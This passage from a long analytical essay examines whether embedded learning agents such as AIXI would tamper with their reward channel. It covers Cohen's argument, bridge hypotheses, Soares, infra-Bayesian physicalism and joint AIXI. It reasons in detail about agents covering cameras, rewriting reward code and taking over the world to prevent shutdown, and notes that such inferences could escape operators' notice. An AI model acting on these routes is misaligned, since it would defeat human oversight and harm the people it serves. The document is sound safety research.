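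The evidence for this assumption is weak, and the paper calls it preliminary. The paper compares successful programs on a public leaderboard, where the width of the smallest good network rose unevenly from 20 units for a task with two state variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. The theorem also covers only routes to the cell that pass through the outside world, so it does not exclude a model in which the agent reaches the cell without leaving the room.

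Just before the proof, Cohen and his co-authors assume, "like all results in computer science", that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. The proof therefore depends on the agent's program staying unchanged, even though the agent can consider tampering with its memory.

AIXI cannot represent that overwriting its code would change how it chooses, because it plans as though it will pick the best action in every future cycle. It can come close, because one of its world models could be a program that, once the code changes, ignores the agent's actions and simulates what the damaged machine would do instead. This program might predict the rewards correctly, but AIXI would still be treating itself as outside the world and choosing well, only with actions that no longer have any effect. AIXI's experience would also contain no example of this happening, so a shorter program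 in which actions always work would fit that experience equally well and get more weight.

### Ever more proximal models

On Hear This Idea, an interviewer asked Cohen whether an agent advanced enough to build a comet defence could just alter its own code. Cohen agreed that it could, but said it would have no reason to while it was maximizing the number the camera sees, since changing the code does not change that number. The interviewer then proposed an even more proximal model, in which the thing to change is inside the computer.

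Cohen replied that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward forever should avoid doing anything new to the computer it runs on, in case it damages its ability to act. One interviewer compared this to people operating on their own brains. His co-host was unpersuaded, because changing a line of code seemed to him much easier than taking over the world. Cohen also replied, as he does about any modest tampering, that the agent would have to take over the world anyway to stop people from shutting it down.

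The second reply matters most because, if it is right, the agent only has to separate the box from everything after it and never has to find the last link. The five-link chain supports this. Suppose the box hypothesis has a weight of 0.95 and the other four share the remaining 0.05 equally. A conclusive paper test eliminates the box hypothesis and leaves each of the others at 0.25. If the agent then keeps a 1 in front of the lens, there is also a 1 in the image, the wire, the cell and the code, so all four hypotheses predict the maximum reward. The three remaining tests could not increase it. An agent that reasons about the value of information would therefore stop testing and put its effort into guarding the camera, the wire and the computer together, without ever needing to touch its own program.

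Cohen's own reasoning about comets also gives the agent some reason to take control further in. An agent that guards against such small risks should also notice that a shorter chain has fewer things that can fail. Suppose the camera and the wire together have a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Taking control further in avoids that risk, and is worthwhile if the agent's chance of ruining itself in the process is below about one in a million. Cohen's surgical caution answers this only for an agent that can estimate that chance, and AIXI would tend to underestimate it, for the reason just given.

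The interviewer also suggested that an agent might hack itself first, because that is easier. Cohen replied that people would switch off such an agent unless the effects were too small to matter. This is a fair point about which agents are dangerous, but it does not show that a learning machine would survive the stage when it can reach its own code and cannot yet defend itself. Some machines might end at that stage, harmlessly and where their designers could see it.

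The interviewers also proposed two changes an agent might make to its own mind. In the first, the agent rewrites itself to believe that the box is the true source of reward. Cohen said that an agent would not expect to gain from this, because it would be discarding hypotheses that its evidence had not ruled out, and one of them might be correct. In the second, the agent erases its memory of every low reward. Cohen asked what model of the world would imply that this maximizes reward, and could think of none that fits the past data. He is clearly right about AIXI, because its formula adds up rewards from the present cycle onwards, and forgetting does not increase any of them. But if a machine computes its average reward from a stored log, deleting the low entries would raise the average. Whether that is a gain depends on whether the log only records the reward or is part of the channel that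 delivers it.

Cohen's reply therefore removes one of the four dependencies. The argument does not need an exact last link, as long as the agent plans far enough ahead to care about being switched off. It still depends on the hypotheses predicting a common quantity, on actions having predictable results and, above all, on the agent expecting to go on collecting reward. The idea of securing reward for a million years depends on that expectation more than the paper test did.

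### The boundary as the modeler's choice

So far the boundary between agent and world has stayed fixed while the hypotheses placed reward at different points along the chain, but the boundary can move too. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes first. The paper starts from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to that goal. It argues that someone must make a choice before applying each condition, and it calls the whole set of choices a reference frame.

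Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, the stick might or might not count as part of the agent, depending on the activity. For goals, they describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer could say is its goal. For adaptation, they consider a fixed rule that maps each input to an output. The rule adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the observer regards the whole rule as one unchanging thing.

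Two of these choices matter for the robot that replaces its own code. The boundary determines whether the old code was part of the agent or part of its surroundings. The standard for adaptation determines whether the machine afterwards is the same agent behaving differently or a new agent. Abel and his colleagues argue philosophically, without defining a frame mathematically or proving their claims. They leave open how to choose a good frame, though the available frames need not be equally useful. One option they mention, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to prefer the description that best explains and predicts what the system does.

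Reinforcement learning gives little help with the choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. The paper calls this dogma the environment spotlight and argues that it makes some questions hard to study in general, including the agent-environment boundary and embedded agency. It recommends dropping this dogma and a second one, that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. It recommends more care with the third, that reward maximization can express every goal, because this holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which rules out goals built on values that have no common measure. The argument about reward provision shares the spotlight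 problem, because it describes the channel in physical detail, down to the paper and the wire, but describes the agent only by what it maximizes.

At the most abstract level, agent and environment differ only in their labels. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and an environment as a function from histories to probabilities over observations. Swapping the names of the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The paper also defines an agent's empowerment as how much its actions can affect what it observes, and its plasticity as how much its observations can affect what it does. The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

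An experimenter needs both empowerment, to hold up the paper, and plasticity, to change plans after seeing the result. Abel and his co-authors speculate that a system is an agent exactly when both quantities are above zero. By that test, a machine that experimented by replacing its whole program with one that ignored all inputs would stop being an agent, because it would have no plasticity from then on. Their symmetry between the two sides holds when only signals are considered, but adding a reward that only one side maximizes breaks it. This also shows how much the argument depends on the reward symbol.

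*Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the boundary at the limit of the agent's control and keeps the computation of reward outside the agent. This rule is less arbitrary, but it gives an odd result here. An agent that has seized the camera can change the image arbitrarily, so by this rule the image is now part of the agent, and the agent no longer has a task in the textbook's sense. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, likewise suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. In this case, the agent at first observes the number in front of the lens and later chooses it.

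### Whether moving the line changes what the agent does

Moving the line certainly changes the labels. Goals can be about the state of the world, about observations or about the agent's internal states, and tampering looks different in each case. An agent with a goal about observations would feed itself false ones, and an agent with a goal about internal states might alter its own memory. In the five-link chain, one physical quantity can fall under all three headings:

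| Where the line falls | Camera image | Memory cell | Value the code returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | Observation | Internal state | Internal state |
| At the cell | World state | Observation | Internal state |
| At the code's output | World state | World state | Observation |

An agent that wants the memory cell to hold a 1 therefore has a goal about the world, about an observation or about itself, depending on the row, even though the hardware is the same in every row. Its behavior often won't show which type of goal it has, because the same sequence of actions can serve any of the three.

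Jiang shows that moving the boundary between agent and environment can change a program's theoretical guarantees without changing the program. In his smallest example, a learner meets one of two situations with equal probability and has one available action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can represent only a single prediction for both, and it predicts 0.5. If the step that merges the two situations is instead counted as part of the environment, there is one situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the learner's prediction is perfect. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 in this version and at least −0.5 in the other, although the program, the data and the single possible action are identical. More generally, Jiang argues that many algorithms behave the same wherever an analyst draws the boundary, once the way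 they represent their predictions is fixed.

By that reasoning, moving the boundary between agent and world in a description of the kitchen robot only relabels the robot's hypotheses. But unlike Jiang's learner, the agent in Cohen's argument represents the boundary. Its world models predict a particular input, and its plans depend on what it thinks can affect that input. If the designers build the boundary into the agent's model of the world, moving it can change what the agent does.

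Two robots might have the same five-link channel but different world models. The first robot's models stop at the memory cell, and it takes the cell's content to be its reward. The second robot's models include the reading code, and it takes the value the code returns to be its reward. Both can type the command that installs new code. The first expects no gain from this, because the cell would still hold 0.6, so it has no motive to type the command. It also doesn't know what would happen to it if it did. The second expects a reward of 1 and will type the command if it thinks it can do so safely. Both predict a reward of 1 from a sheet of paper in front of the lens, since the camera lies outside the line between agent and world in either case. The choice between the box and the camera is the same for both robots, and they differ only over the code.

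## Which event a signal is about, and how an agent locates its own inputs

When a person sees a snake, light from the snake forms an image on the retina, and the image produces a state in the brain. Most people would say that the brain state is about the snake. But the retinal image also caused the brain state, and more directly. In philosophy of mind, the problem of distal content, which Garson describes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, is to explain why a perception is about the distant object and not about some later link between the object and the brain. The same problem arises for reward if we replace the snake with the box and the eye with the camera.

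### What a signal carries information about

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined the information in a signal by a conditional probability. A signal $r$ carries the information that a source $s$ has the property $F$ when

$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F\mid k)<1$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes this certain. Dretske insisted on certainty because lower probabilities shrink along a chain. If each of two links preserves a fact with probability 0.91, the pair may preserve it with a probability of only about 0.83. A threshold of 0.9 would then let information disappear between the ends of the chain, although neither link had lost it.

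With the threshold at 1, information passes down a chain intact, which Dretske called the xerox principle. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and also that somebody is pressing the button. By the same principle, a reward of 0.6 in an untouched channel carries information about the box, the image, the wire and the memory cell. Dretske accepted that a signal has no single informational content, and he warned against confusing information with meaning.

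His definition does distinguish the box from the camera image if somebody might hold a sheet of paper in front of the lens. A reward of 1 then no longer guarantees that the box shows 1, so strictly it carries no information about the box, though it still carries information about the image. If the receiver knows the lens is clear, that fact is part of $k$, and the reward again carries information about the box. Whether a reward carries information about the box therefore depends on what the agent can take for granted about the channel, which an agent that can reach the camera can change.

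Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities to determine what a belief is about, along with 240 combinations of them. Some of the theories can solve the distality problem and some can solve the disjunction problem, but none can solve both. To solve the distality problem, a theory must allow a belief to be about a dog and not about the retinal image of a dog. To solve the disjunction problem, it must allow the belief to be about a dog and not about "a dog or a distant fox", even if distant foxes sometimes trigger it, since otherwise the belief could never be mistaken.

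One of the eight theories selects the event $X$ with the highest $P(X\mid B)$, the probability of $X$ given the arrival of a high reward, $B$. Suppose the box shows a high number nine times in ten, and the camera registers it half of those times and never otherwise. The wire sends a high reward whenever the camera registers a high number, and mistakenly sends one in a tenth of the remaining cases. Given a high reward, the probability that the box is high is 98 per cent and the probability that the image is high is only 89 per cent, so the theory selects the box. But it does so only because high numbers on the box are so common. It would also select "the box is high or someone is holding up a card" over "the box is high", because adding an alternative never lowers a probability.

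Another of the theories selects the event $X$ with the highest $P(B\mid X)$, the probability of the reward given that event. It handles alternatives because, if $X$ and $Y$ never happen together, $P(B\mid X\text{ or }Y)$ is an average of $P(B\mid X)$ and $P(B\mid Y)$ and can't exceed the larger one. But the same averaging keeps the theory from selecting distant causes. If the box affects the reward only through the image, the probability of a high reward given a high box is an average of its probabilities with and without a high image. This average can't exceed the probability given a high image, so the theory never prefers the box to the image.

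### Functions, routes and constancy

Other philosophers determine what a signal is about by asking what the perceptual mechanism is for. A toad has a cluster of midbrain cells that fire when it sees a worm. On a function-based account, the firing is about worms because the toad's visual system has the function of making those cells fire in response to worms. Garson explains that this doesn't settle what the firing is about, because the system evolved to respond to worms by responding to worm-shaped retinal images, so it has the function of responding to both.

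The philosopher Karen Neander proposed a tie-breaker. If candidate A carries information about candidate B, but not the reverse, the signal is about B. The retinal image carries information about the worm, but not the reverse, so the firing is about the worm. The rule also works for the reward channel, which was built to respond to the box and does so by responding to images. The image carries information about the box, but not the reverse, so the reward is about the box. However, the rule can be applied again. The box carries information about how good the world is, so the reward may be about that.

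The designers would be pleased in this case, but the philosopher Peter Schulte objected that the rule can pick out too distant a cause. He imagined insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that have evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Under Neander's rule, the toad's perception would be about potassium, although she wanted perceptions to be about visible surfaces.

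Dretske himself had proposed a different answer in 1986, and Garson defends it. A kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either can produce the same brain state. The state isn't about the image or the sound, since either one would have produced it. The snake is the only candidate that isn't arbitrary. The state isn't about "this image or that sound" either, because the rat can learn to recognize a snake by a new sign, such as its smell, so no fixed list of images and sounds would be complete.

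Suppose the designers make the box speak the number as well and give the computer a microphone. "The reward is the number in the image" now fails whenever the lens is dark and the sound gets through. But a computer has to merge the two readings into one reward, and after that point there is only one route. "The reward is the number on the wire after the readings merge" therefore fits every case, however many sensors the designers add. Dretske didn't have this difficulty because, in his example, the routes meet at the brain state itself.

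Schulte's own answer relies on constancy mechanisms, which let an animal track a stable feature through changing sensations. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its retinal image grows. Many different images produce this perception, so it can't be about any particular one. Schulte adds that the content should be the least disjunctive of the normal causes, and the most immediate one if several remain. Garson calls the preference for less disjunctive causes ad hoc. An agent like AIXI would have a reason for it, however, because a list of alternatives usually takes more bits to write down.

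The character-recognition program behind the camera acts as a constancy mechanism, because it returns 0.6 for large and small figures, in bright and dim light. The reward is therefore not about any particular pattern of pixels. But the program also returns 1 for a 1 on a sheet of paper. "The box shows a 1" and "there is a 1 in front of the lens" are about equally natural descriptions of what the reward is about, and Schulte's last condition favors the second because it is more immediate. On this account, a reward of 1 is accurate even when the 1 is on a sheet of paper.

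Dretske conceded that his answer requires more than one route from cause to signal. In his view, a bacterium that finds north with a single internal magnet has no clear capacity to misrepresent anything, and there is no principled way to choose between the near and distant causes of its state. The same applies to a reward that arrives through one camera and one wire. Neander's rule gives a determinate answer even for a single route, but it depends on the channel's history, because the designers' purposes supply the function. Cohen and colleagues describe tampering as separating the reward from its "intended referent", and a function-based account can explain what makes that referent the intended one.

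None of these answers improves the distal model's predictions. If the reward is about the box, then a reward of 1 from a sheet of paper is an error, but the agent still receives the 1, as the proximal model predicted. The philosophers' answers would affect the agent's plans only if it cared about what its reward means as well as how large it is.

### Physical theories and bridges

A learning agent needs to know which event in its model of the world *is* its reward. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that this question never arises for AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs, and the symbols they print are its inputs by definition. Bensinger calls this fixed rule a bridge axiom. If a program simulates a city and prints the reading of one camera, AIXI cannot consider whether some other part of the city is its input. Bensinger wants to replace the axiom with bridge hypotheses, which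 connect physical events to the agent's inputs and which the agent can weigh and revise.

The idea is easier to see in symbols. Let $T$ be a physical theory, which gives a probability to each course of events $\omega$ that might follow a series of actions $\alpha$. Let $\beta$ be a bridge, a rule that reads the agent's reward off a course of events. Together they make a world model:

$$\nu_{T,\beta}(r_t=x\mid\alpha)=P_T\big(\beta_t(\omega)=x\mid\alpha\big)$$

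The distal model is the pair $(T,\beta_{\text{box}})$ and the proximal model is the pair $(T,\beta_{\text{image}})$. Both can use the same physical theory $T$, in which a sheet of paper changes the image but not the box. They differ only in the bridge $\beta$, which specifies where the reward is read. The chain has five links, so the same theory can be paired with five bridges, one for each link.

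If the length of a world model is the length of its theory plus the length of its bridge, the ratio of the starting weights is

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(T)-\ell(\beta_{\text{box}})}}{2^{-\ell(T)-\ell(\beta_{\text{image}})}}=2^{\,\ell(\beta_{\text{image}})-\ell(\beta_{\text{box}})}$$

Both models must describe the planet, the room and the computer, so the length of that description doesn't favor either one. Cohen's assumption that the agent isn't heavily biased towards the distal model is therefore an assumption about how much each model must add to specify which event in that world determines the reward. The chess program is different because only the proximal model needs a theory of the physical world.

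Splitting the models this way also shows that an embedded agent might not need Cohen's experiment. The theory $T$ can describe the agent's own computer. If the agent knows that its program takes its reward from a certain memory cell, it can work out that a sheet of paper would put a 1 there, and reject $\beta_{\text{box}}$ without touching the camera. It could learn this from a wiring diagram or by studying similar machines, much as Bensinger says he could predict a drug's effects on himself by studying its effects on other brains. He argues that AIXI can't draw that kind of inference because it doesn't regard any other machine as the same kind of thing as itself. So in this respect embedding makes Cohen's conclusion easier to reach, and an agent could reach it without doing anything its operators would notice.

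Bensinger admits that his proposal is informal and that nobody has shown that simple universes with simple bridges make a better starting point. One comment under *The Problem with AIXI* objects that bridges shift the problem without solving it. In the commenter's example, AIXI looks through a magnifying glass and sees everything upside down. Because the lights are still overhead, it concludes that the glass flips its view. AIXI has now formed a hypothesis about how the world affects its inputs, yet it is still a dualistic agent. The commenter asks what distinguishes reading glasses from retinas, or a filter in the world from a filter in the agent.

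This is a good objection to any bridge that works like a lens, and it resembles the difficulty of finding the last link in a reward channel. But while a magnifying glass only changes what AIXI sees, a bridge hypothesis can imply that the agent will have no inputs at all after certain physical events.

### Soares's two problems

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to say exactly what a theory of embedded learning would have to solve. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, distinguishes a problem of induction, in which an agent must learn about a universe that contains and computes it, from a problem of interaction, in which it must also achieve goals there. He starts from the problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964 for a predictor outside its environment. The environment $M$ prints one bit per turn, $M_t$, and the predictor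 $A$ gives a probability $A_t$ that the bit will be 1. Its score is

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\sum_{t}\Big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\Big]$$

where $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of the environment's program. The square bracket is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came.

To write this down, Solomonoff had to choose a set of environments, a way to score predictions and a weight for each environment. Soares argues that all three choices become hard for an embedded agent:

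- The environments should be those that contain the agent. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it takes for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm, and the set must include the real universe, whose physics may still surprise us.
- It is unclear what should earn a good score. An agent might build better sensors, or it might make its surroundings easier to predict. By prediction alone, a robot that glued a blank card over its own lens would do very well.
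- The weights should favor simple universes, but measuring simplicity may be difficult when the possible universes are no longer just computer programs.

An agent that considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps between turns also gives zero probability to its own existence. It has to simulate many of these environments, so it runs for more than $t$ steps itself, and so does any universe that contains it.

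To illustrate the interaction problem, Soares describes a game that no dualistic model can represent. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If two agents both crack the box, one with an efficient calculation and the other with a wasteful one that overheats it, only the first gets the prizes. The reward therefore depends on how the agent arrived at its action as well as on the action itself. This is a problem for Cohen's definition of what it takes to model a feature of the world, which compares probabilities after each sequence of actions. In this game, the actions alone don't determine those probabilities.

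Soares also described the trick with a photograph of smiling faces, seven years before Cohen, Hutter and Osborne did. He concluded that no general repair is possible while designers score agents by what the agents observe, and that designers have to look at what actually happens. His evidence that optimizers find unintended routes includes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

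Scoring agents by what happens requires another kind of bridge, from the agent's physics to the designers' goals. Soares imagines rewarding an agent for making diamond, which designers might define as carbon atoms bonded to four others. If the agent's best theory is about quantum fields, someone has to work out what in the theory corresponds to atoms, and the match will have edge cases. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. The distal model has the same problem, because "the number on the box" must correspond to something in $T$. That might make $\beta_{\text{box}}$ long, though the number in the camera's image isn't a basic quantity of physics either.

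### The anvil

AIXI has no hypothesis about where it is in the world, and critics argue that it therefore can't understand its own destruction. In their example, AIXI drops an anvil on the computer that runs it. It still expects further observations and rewards, because its hypotheses are about nothing else. Bensinger guesses that AIXI might expect to see better after smashing its camera, if grit has been getting on the lens, or even to lift heavier things once its clumsy body is gone.

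Bensinger writes the essay as a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI, who suggests punishing it slightly whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger gives three replies. AIXI would learn to fear only what its trainers think is dangerous. It would notice that punishments come from hands on a button, and might test what happens when the hands are gone. And it might suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, in which case a small punishment near the edge would not stop it from jumping to find out. The same reasoning leads Cohen's agent to hold up a sheet of paper, but AIXI would not survive its experiment.

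The defender then proposes a special symbol for death that no other symbol can follow. Bensinger answers that AIXI would hardly ever expect it, because a program with an unprecedented ending is longer than one that continues as before. Some versions of AIXI treat the end of their inputs as zero reward forever, so they can represent an ending, but they still need a reason to connect it with the anvil.

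Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. He argues that people believed for centuries that they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. According to a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, he reasons that AIXI would see its own actions through its camera, as a person writing sees the hand that holds the pen. It would then build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

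People feel pain, which weakens the comparison with AIXI. Those who can't feel it injure themselves, sometimes fatally. Engineers could give AIXI a substitute by lowering its reward whenever sensors on its body detect strain, and it would learn to avoid the signal long before it learned what the signal meant. But this depends on which sensors the engineers choose, so Bensinger's point about dangers that the trainers miss still applies.

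Wyeth and Hutter, who wrote together about AIXI's failures as an embedded agent, disagreed for some time about the anvil problem before they found that they had different agents in mind. If AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward, the definition determines what it does after any history it could have produced, but not what it does after an action it would never have chosen, such as one an engineer caused by putting an electrode in its circuits.

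The simplest extension takes the recorded action as given. Wyeth compares this AIXI to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. That person learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves. Similarly, AIXI learns nothing from the electrode about how its own choices depend on its circuits, and it may well drop the anvil.

Hutter's expectation fits another version, which ignores the recorded actions. It goes back over its percepts $e$, meaning its observations and rewards, and recomputes what it would have done at each step:

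$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_{<t}\,e_{<t})$$

Suppose AIXI chooses to move its arm left and the electrode makes the arm go right. This version recomputes "left" but sees through its camera that the arm went right. After enough cases, the simplest explanation for the mismatch is that interfering with a particular piece of hardware breaks the connection between AIXI's choices and its movements. An anvil dropped on that hardware would probably break the connection permanently and might end AIXI's rewards, so AIXI avoids the anvil without ever having to believe that the hardware produces its choices.

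Wyeth supports this with a theorem. Let $f$ be a rule for garbling actions, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment $\mu$ with the garbling built in. If $V$ is expected total reward and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the version that recomputes its actions, then

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The left side describes an agent whose own circuits garble its actions, and the right side describes ordinary AIXI in a world that garbles them after they leave the agent. The two perform equally well, and AIXI can learn about such a world if $f$ is computable.

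For this to prevent the accident with the anvil, the agent has to see its own movements, and engineers have to interfere with it harmlessly before giving it powerful limbs. Wyeth adds that his agent learns about its physical basis only from the effects of such interference, and perhaps can't infer it just from seeing other computers. The rule $f$ changes only actions, and the recomputation relies on an accurate record of past percepts, so an experiment that overwrote this record would spoil it. Wyeth's agent can therefore learn to be careful with its processor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can learn to be careful with the memory that stores its rewards.

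### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel tried to remove the assumed boundary between agent and world. In their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. One of these programs is the agent's own source code, $G$, which takes a history $h$ and returns an action $G(h)$. The agent locates itself by working out on which histories the universe runs $G$, since no part of the hypothesis labels physical events as the agent's inputs.

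This requires a test for whether the universe is running a program, which Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform. Roughly, the universe is running a program if its physical state depends on what the program outputs. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, so the theory allows a probability of at most $1-0.7=0.3$ that the universe isn't running the program. If the output made no difference to the lamp, the limit would be 1. The test never proves that a program *isn't* running, because a closer look at the universe could still reveal a trace of it.

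The test also requires an agent that can be uncertain without exact probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. With a single distribution, the bridge transform fails because it implies, more or less, that the universe is always running every program.

One reason Kosoy and Appel give for preferring physical descriptions is that they make arbitrary exceptions to a world model harder to specify. "All the pixels go black" is a short description in terms of observations but a very long one in terms of atoms. A dualistic agent can therefore add an exception such as "after the pixels go black, everything changes" to any world model with few extra bits, so it should be quite unsure what would happen if someone threw a towel over its camera. For a physicalist agent, the towel is cloth in front of a lens, and an exception to the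 laws of physics at that moment would take many more bits to specify.

In this theory, the camera, wire and memory cell that make up a reward channel are ordinary physical objects with no special status. The agent minimizes a loss, which works like reward with the sign reversed and depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. Designers have to choose this loss function, and they could make it depend on the histories that the agent's own code receives. Kosoy and Appel call such an agent selfish. If high rewards in those histories mean a low loss, the agent wants the universe to run $G$ on histories full of high rewards. Putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera helps bring this about, so the agent still has an incentive to tamper.

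The loss could instead depend on some other computation, such as Kosoy and Appel's example of a simulation of the physics that defines diamonds. If designers could specify the number on the box in a similar way, the camera would only be evidence about that number, and the agent would gain nothing by covering it. Either kind of loss function already fixes which quantity matters, so the agent doesn't need to test whether the distal or the proximal model is true of its goal. But the designers then have to specify that quantity themselves, whereas Cohen's agent was supposed to learn it.

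Kosoy considers the strongest objection to the theory to be that the universe running more computations can never increase the loss. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and for a selfish agent, so is its own death. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the anvil even without training. But people can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy says she doesn't know how the theory should represent them. A selfish agent of this kind would also never object to being copied, however low the copy's rewards.

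Kosoy and Appel worked out the theory for a finite set of programs and a fixed number of steps, and when they published it they had not yet proved that it improves learning. But once someone specifies the program $G$, the theory gives a definite answer about replacing the code that reads the memory cell. If $G$ includes the reading code, the replacement creates a different program. A selfish agent then places no value on the histories the new program receives, unless the new program happens to run the old one inside it. If $G$ begins after the reading code, the replacement is another object in the channel, and making it return 1 gives $G$ a history full of 1s. Kosoy and Appel take the agent's source code as given, so their theory still has a boundary between agent and world, but around a program instead of a body.

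## Theorems about agents that predict their own actions

Ordinary AIXI's world models take its actions as given, but a complete hypothesis about an embedded agent's world would also predict them. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to give AIXI such hypotheses, which is to keep weighting hypotheses by simplicity but have each one predict the agent's actions as well as its inputs. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

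### One mixture instead of two

Suppose that an agent is uncertain about its own policy $\pi$ as well as its environment $\nu$. It could list every policy and every environment that a program can generate, and give each pair a weight:

$$\xi_{\text{dual}}(h_{\le t})=\sum_{\pi,\nu}2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the percept (the observation and reward) at step $k$, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program for a policy or an environment. Wyeth and Hutter call this the dualistic mixture. Each pair's weight is a policy weight times an environment weight, so the sum splits into a sum over policies times a sum over environments. When the agent works out what would follow an action, the policy part cancels, leaving AIXI's usual mixture of environments, up to a constant factor. An agent can therefore predict its own actions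 without treating its choice to run a test as evidence about the world.

The joint distribution does away with the pairs. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is now a single program that prints the whole record, with actions and percepts in turn, and its weight $w_i$ depends on the length of that one program. To plan, the agent needs a prediction for each action it might take, so it conditions on the action:

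$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\;\propto\;w_i(h_{<t})\times\nu_i(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

The last factor is new. It increases the weight of a hypothesis that gave a high probability to the action under consideration, and the agent uses these adjusted weights to predict the reward. Joint AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward according to these predictions.

Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. It ranks each action by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, which is closer to how ordinary AIXI plans.

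### Considering the test

Suppose a robot's record fits the distal and proximal models equally well, and each has a weight of 0.5. Both models now also describe the robot. The probability that it covers its camera with a high number at the next step is 0.01 under the distal model and 0.2 under the proximal model. These numbers are invented, but the difference is plausible. Covering the camera this way raises the robot's reward only if the proximal model is true, so robots might well do it more often in a world where that model is true.

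When joint AIXI considers covering the camera, the weight of the proximal model becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.01}=\frac{0.1}{0.105}\approx 0.95$$

For ordinary AIXI, the proximal model's weight stays at 0.5 because nothing has happened yet. When joint AIXI considers leaving the camera alone, the same rule gives the proximal model a weight of about 0.45. Joint AIXI therefore compares the two actions using different beliefs about where its reward comes from.

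This affects how much reward the agent expects from covering the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the card has a 1 on it, ordinary AIXI expects 0.8 and joint AIXI expects 0.98. Both expect 0.6 from leaving the camera alone.

The effect is larger for an agent that starts out doubting the proximal model. In the earlier example, an agent with a credence of 0.05 in that model needed more than 31 remaining steps for a conclusive test to be worth a step's work. When joint AIXI considers the test, its odds for the proximal model rise by a factor of 20, from 1:19 to 20:19, which raises its credence to about 0.51. It would therefore run the test with only four steps left. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 bits, which cancels all of the bias towards the distal model in that example.

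Different numbers could have the opposite effect. Suppose robots in distal worlds often cover the lens while dusting, so that the action has probability 0.2 under the distal model and 0.01 under the proximal model. Considering the action then lowers the probability of the proximal model to about 0.05, and the expected reward from covering the camera is only 0.62. Self-prediction therefore makes an agent more or less inclined to tamper depending on what its hypotheses imply about agents like itself.

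Joint AIXI's paper test isn't a clean experiment, because the agent's beliefs change in response to its own action as well as the result. Suppose each model allows for a misreading one time in a hundred, and a reward of 0.6 arrives although the card shows 1. Ordinary AIXI would lower the proximal model's probability from 0.5 to 0.01. Joint AIXI would still give that model a probability of about 0.17, because it also counts the movement of the robot's own arm as evidence for it.

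The robot could toss a coin and cover the camera only if the coin lands heads. Both models would then give the action a probability of one half, and the extra factor would cancel. But tossing the coin is also an action, and if the models give it different probabilities, that difference will still affect the result of the experiment.

The robot's choice is doubtful evidence for either model. Its program determines how it acts after a given history, and both models agree about the history so far. If both contained an exact copy of the program, they would give the action the same probability, so considering the action would not favor either model. The ratio of 20 to 1 therefore arises because the robot doesn't know its own program.

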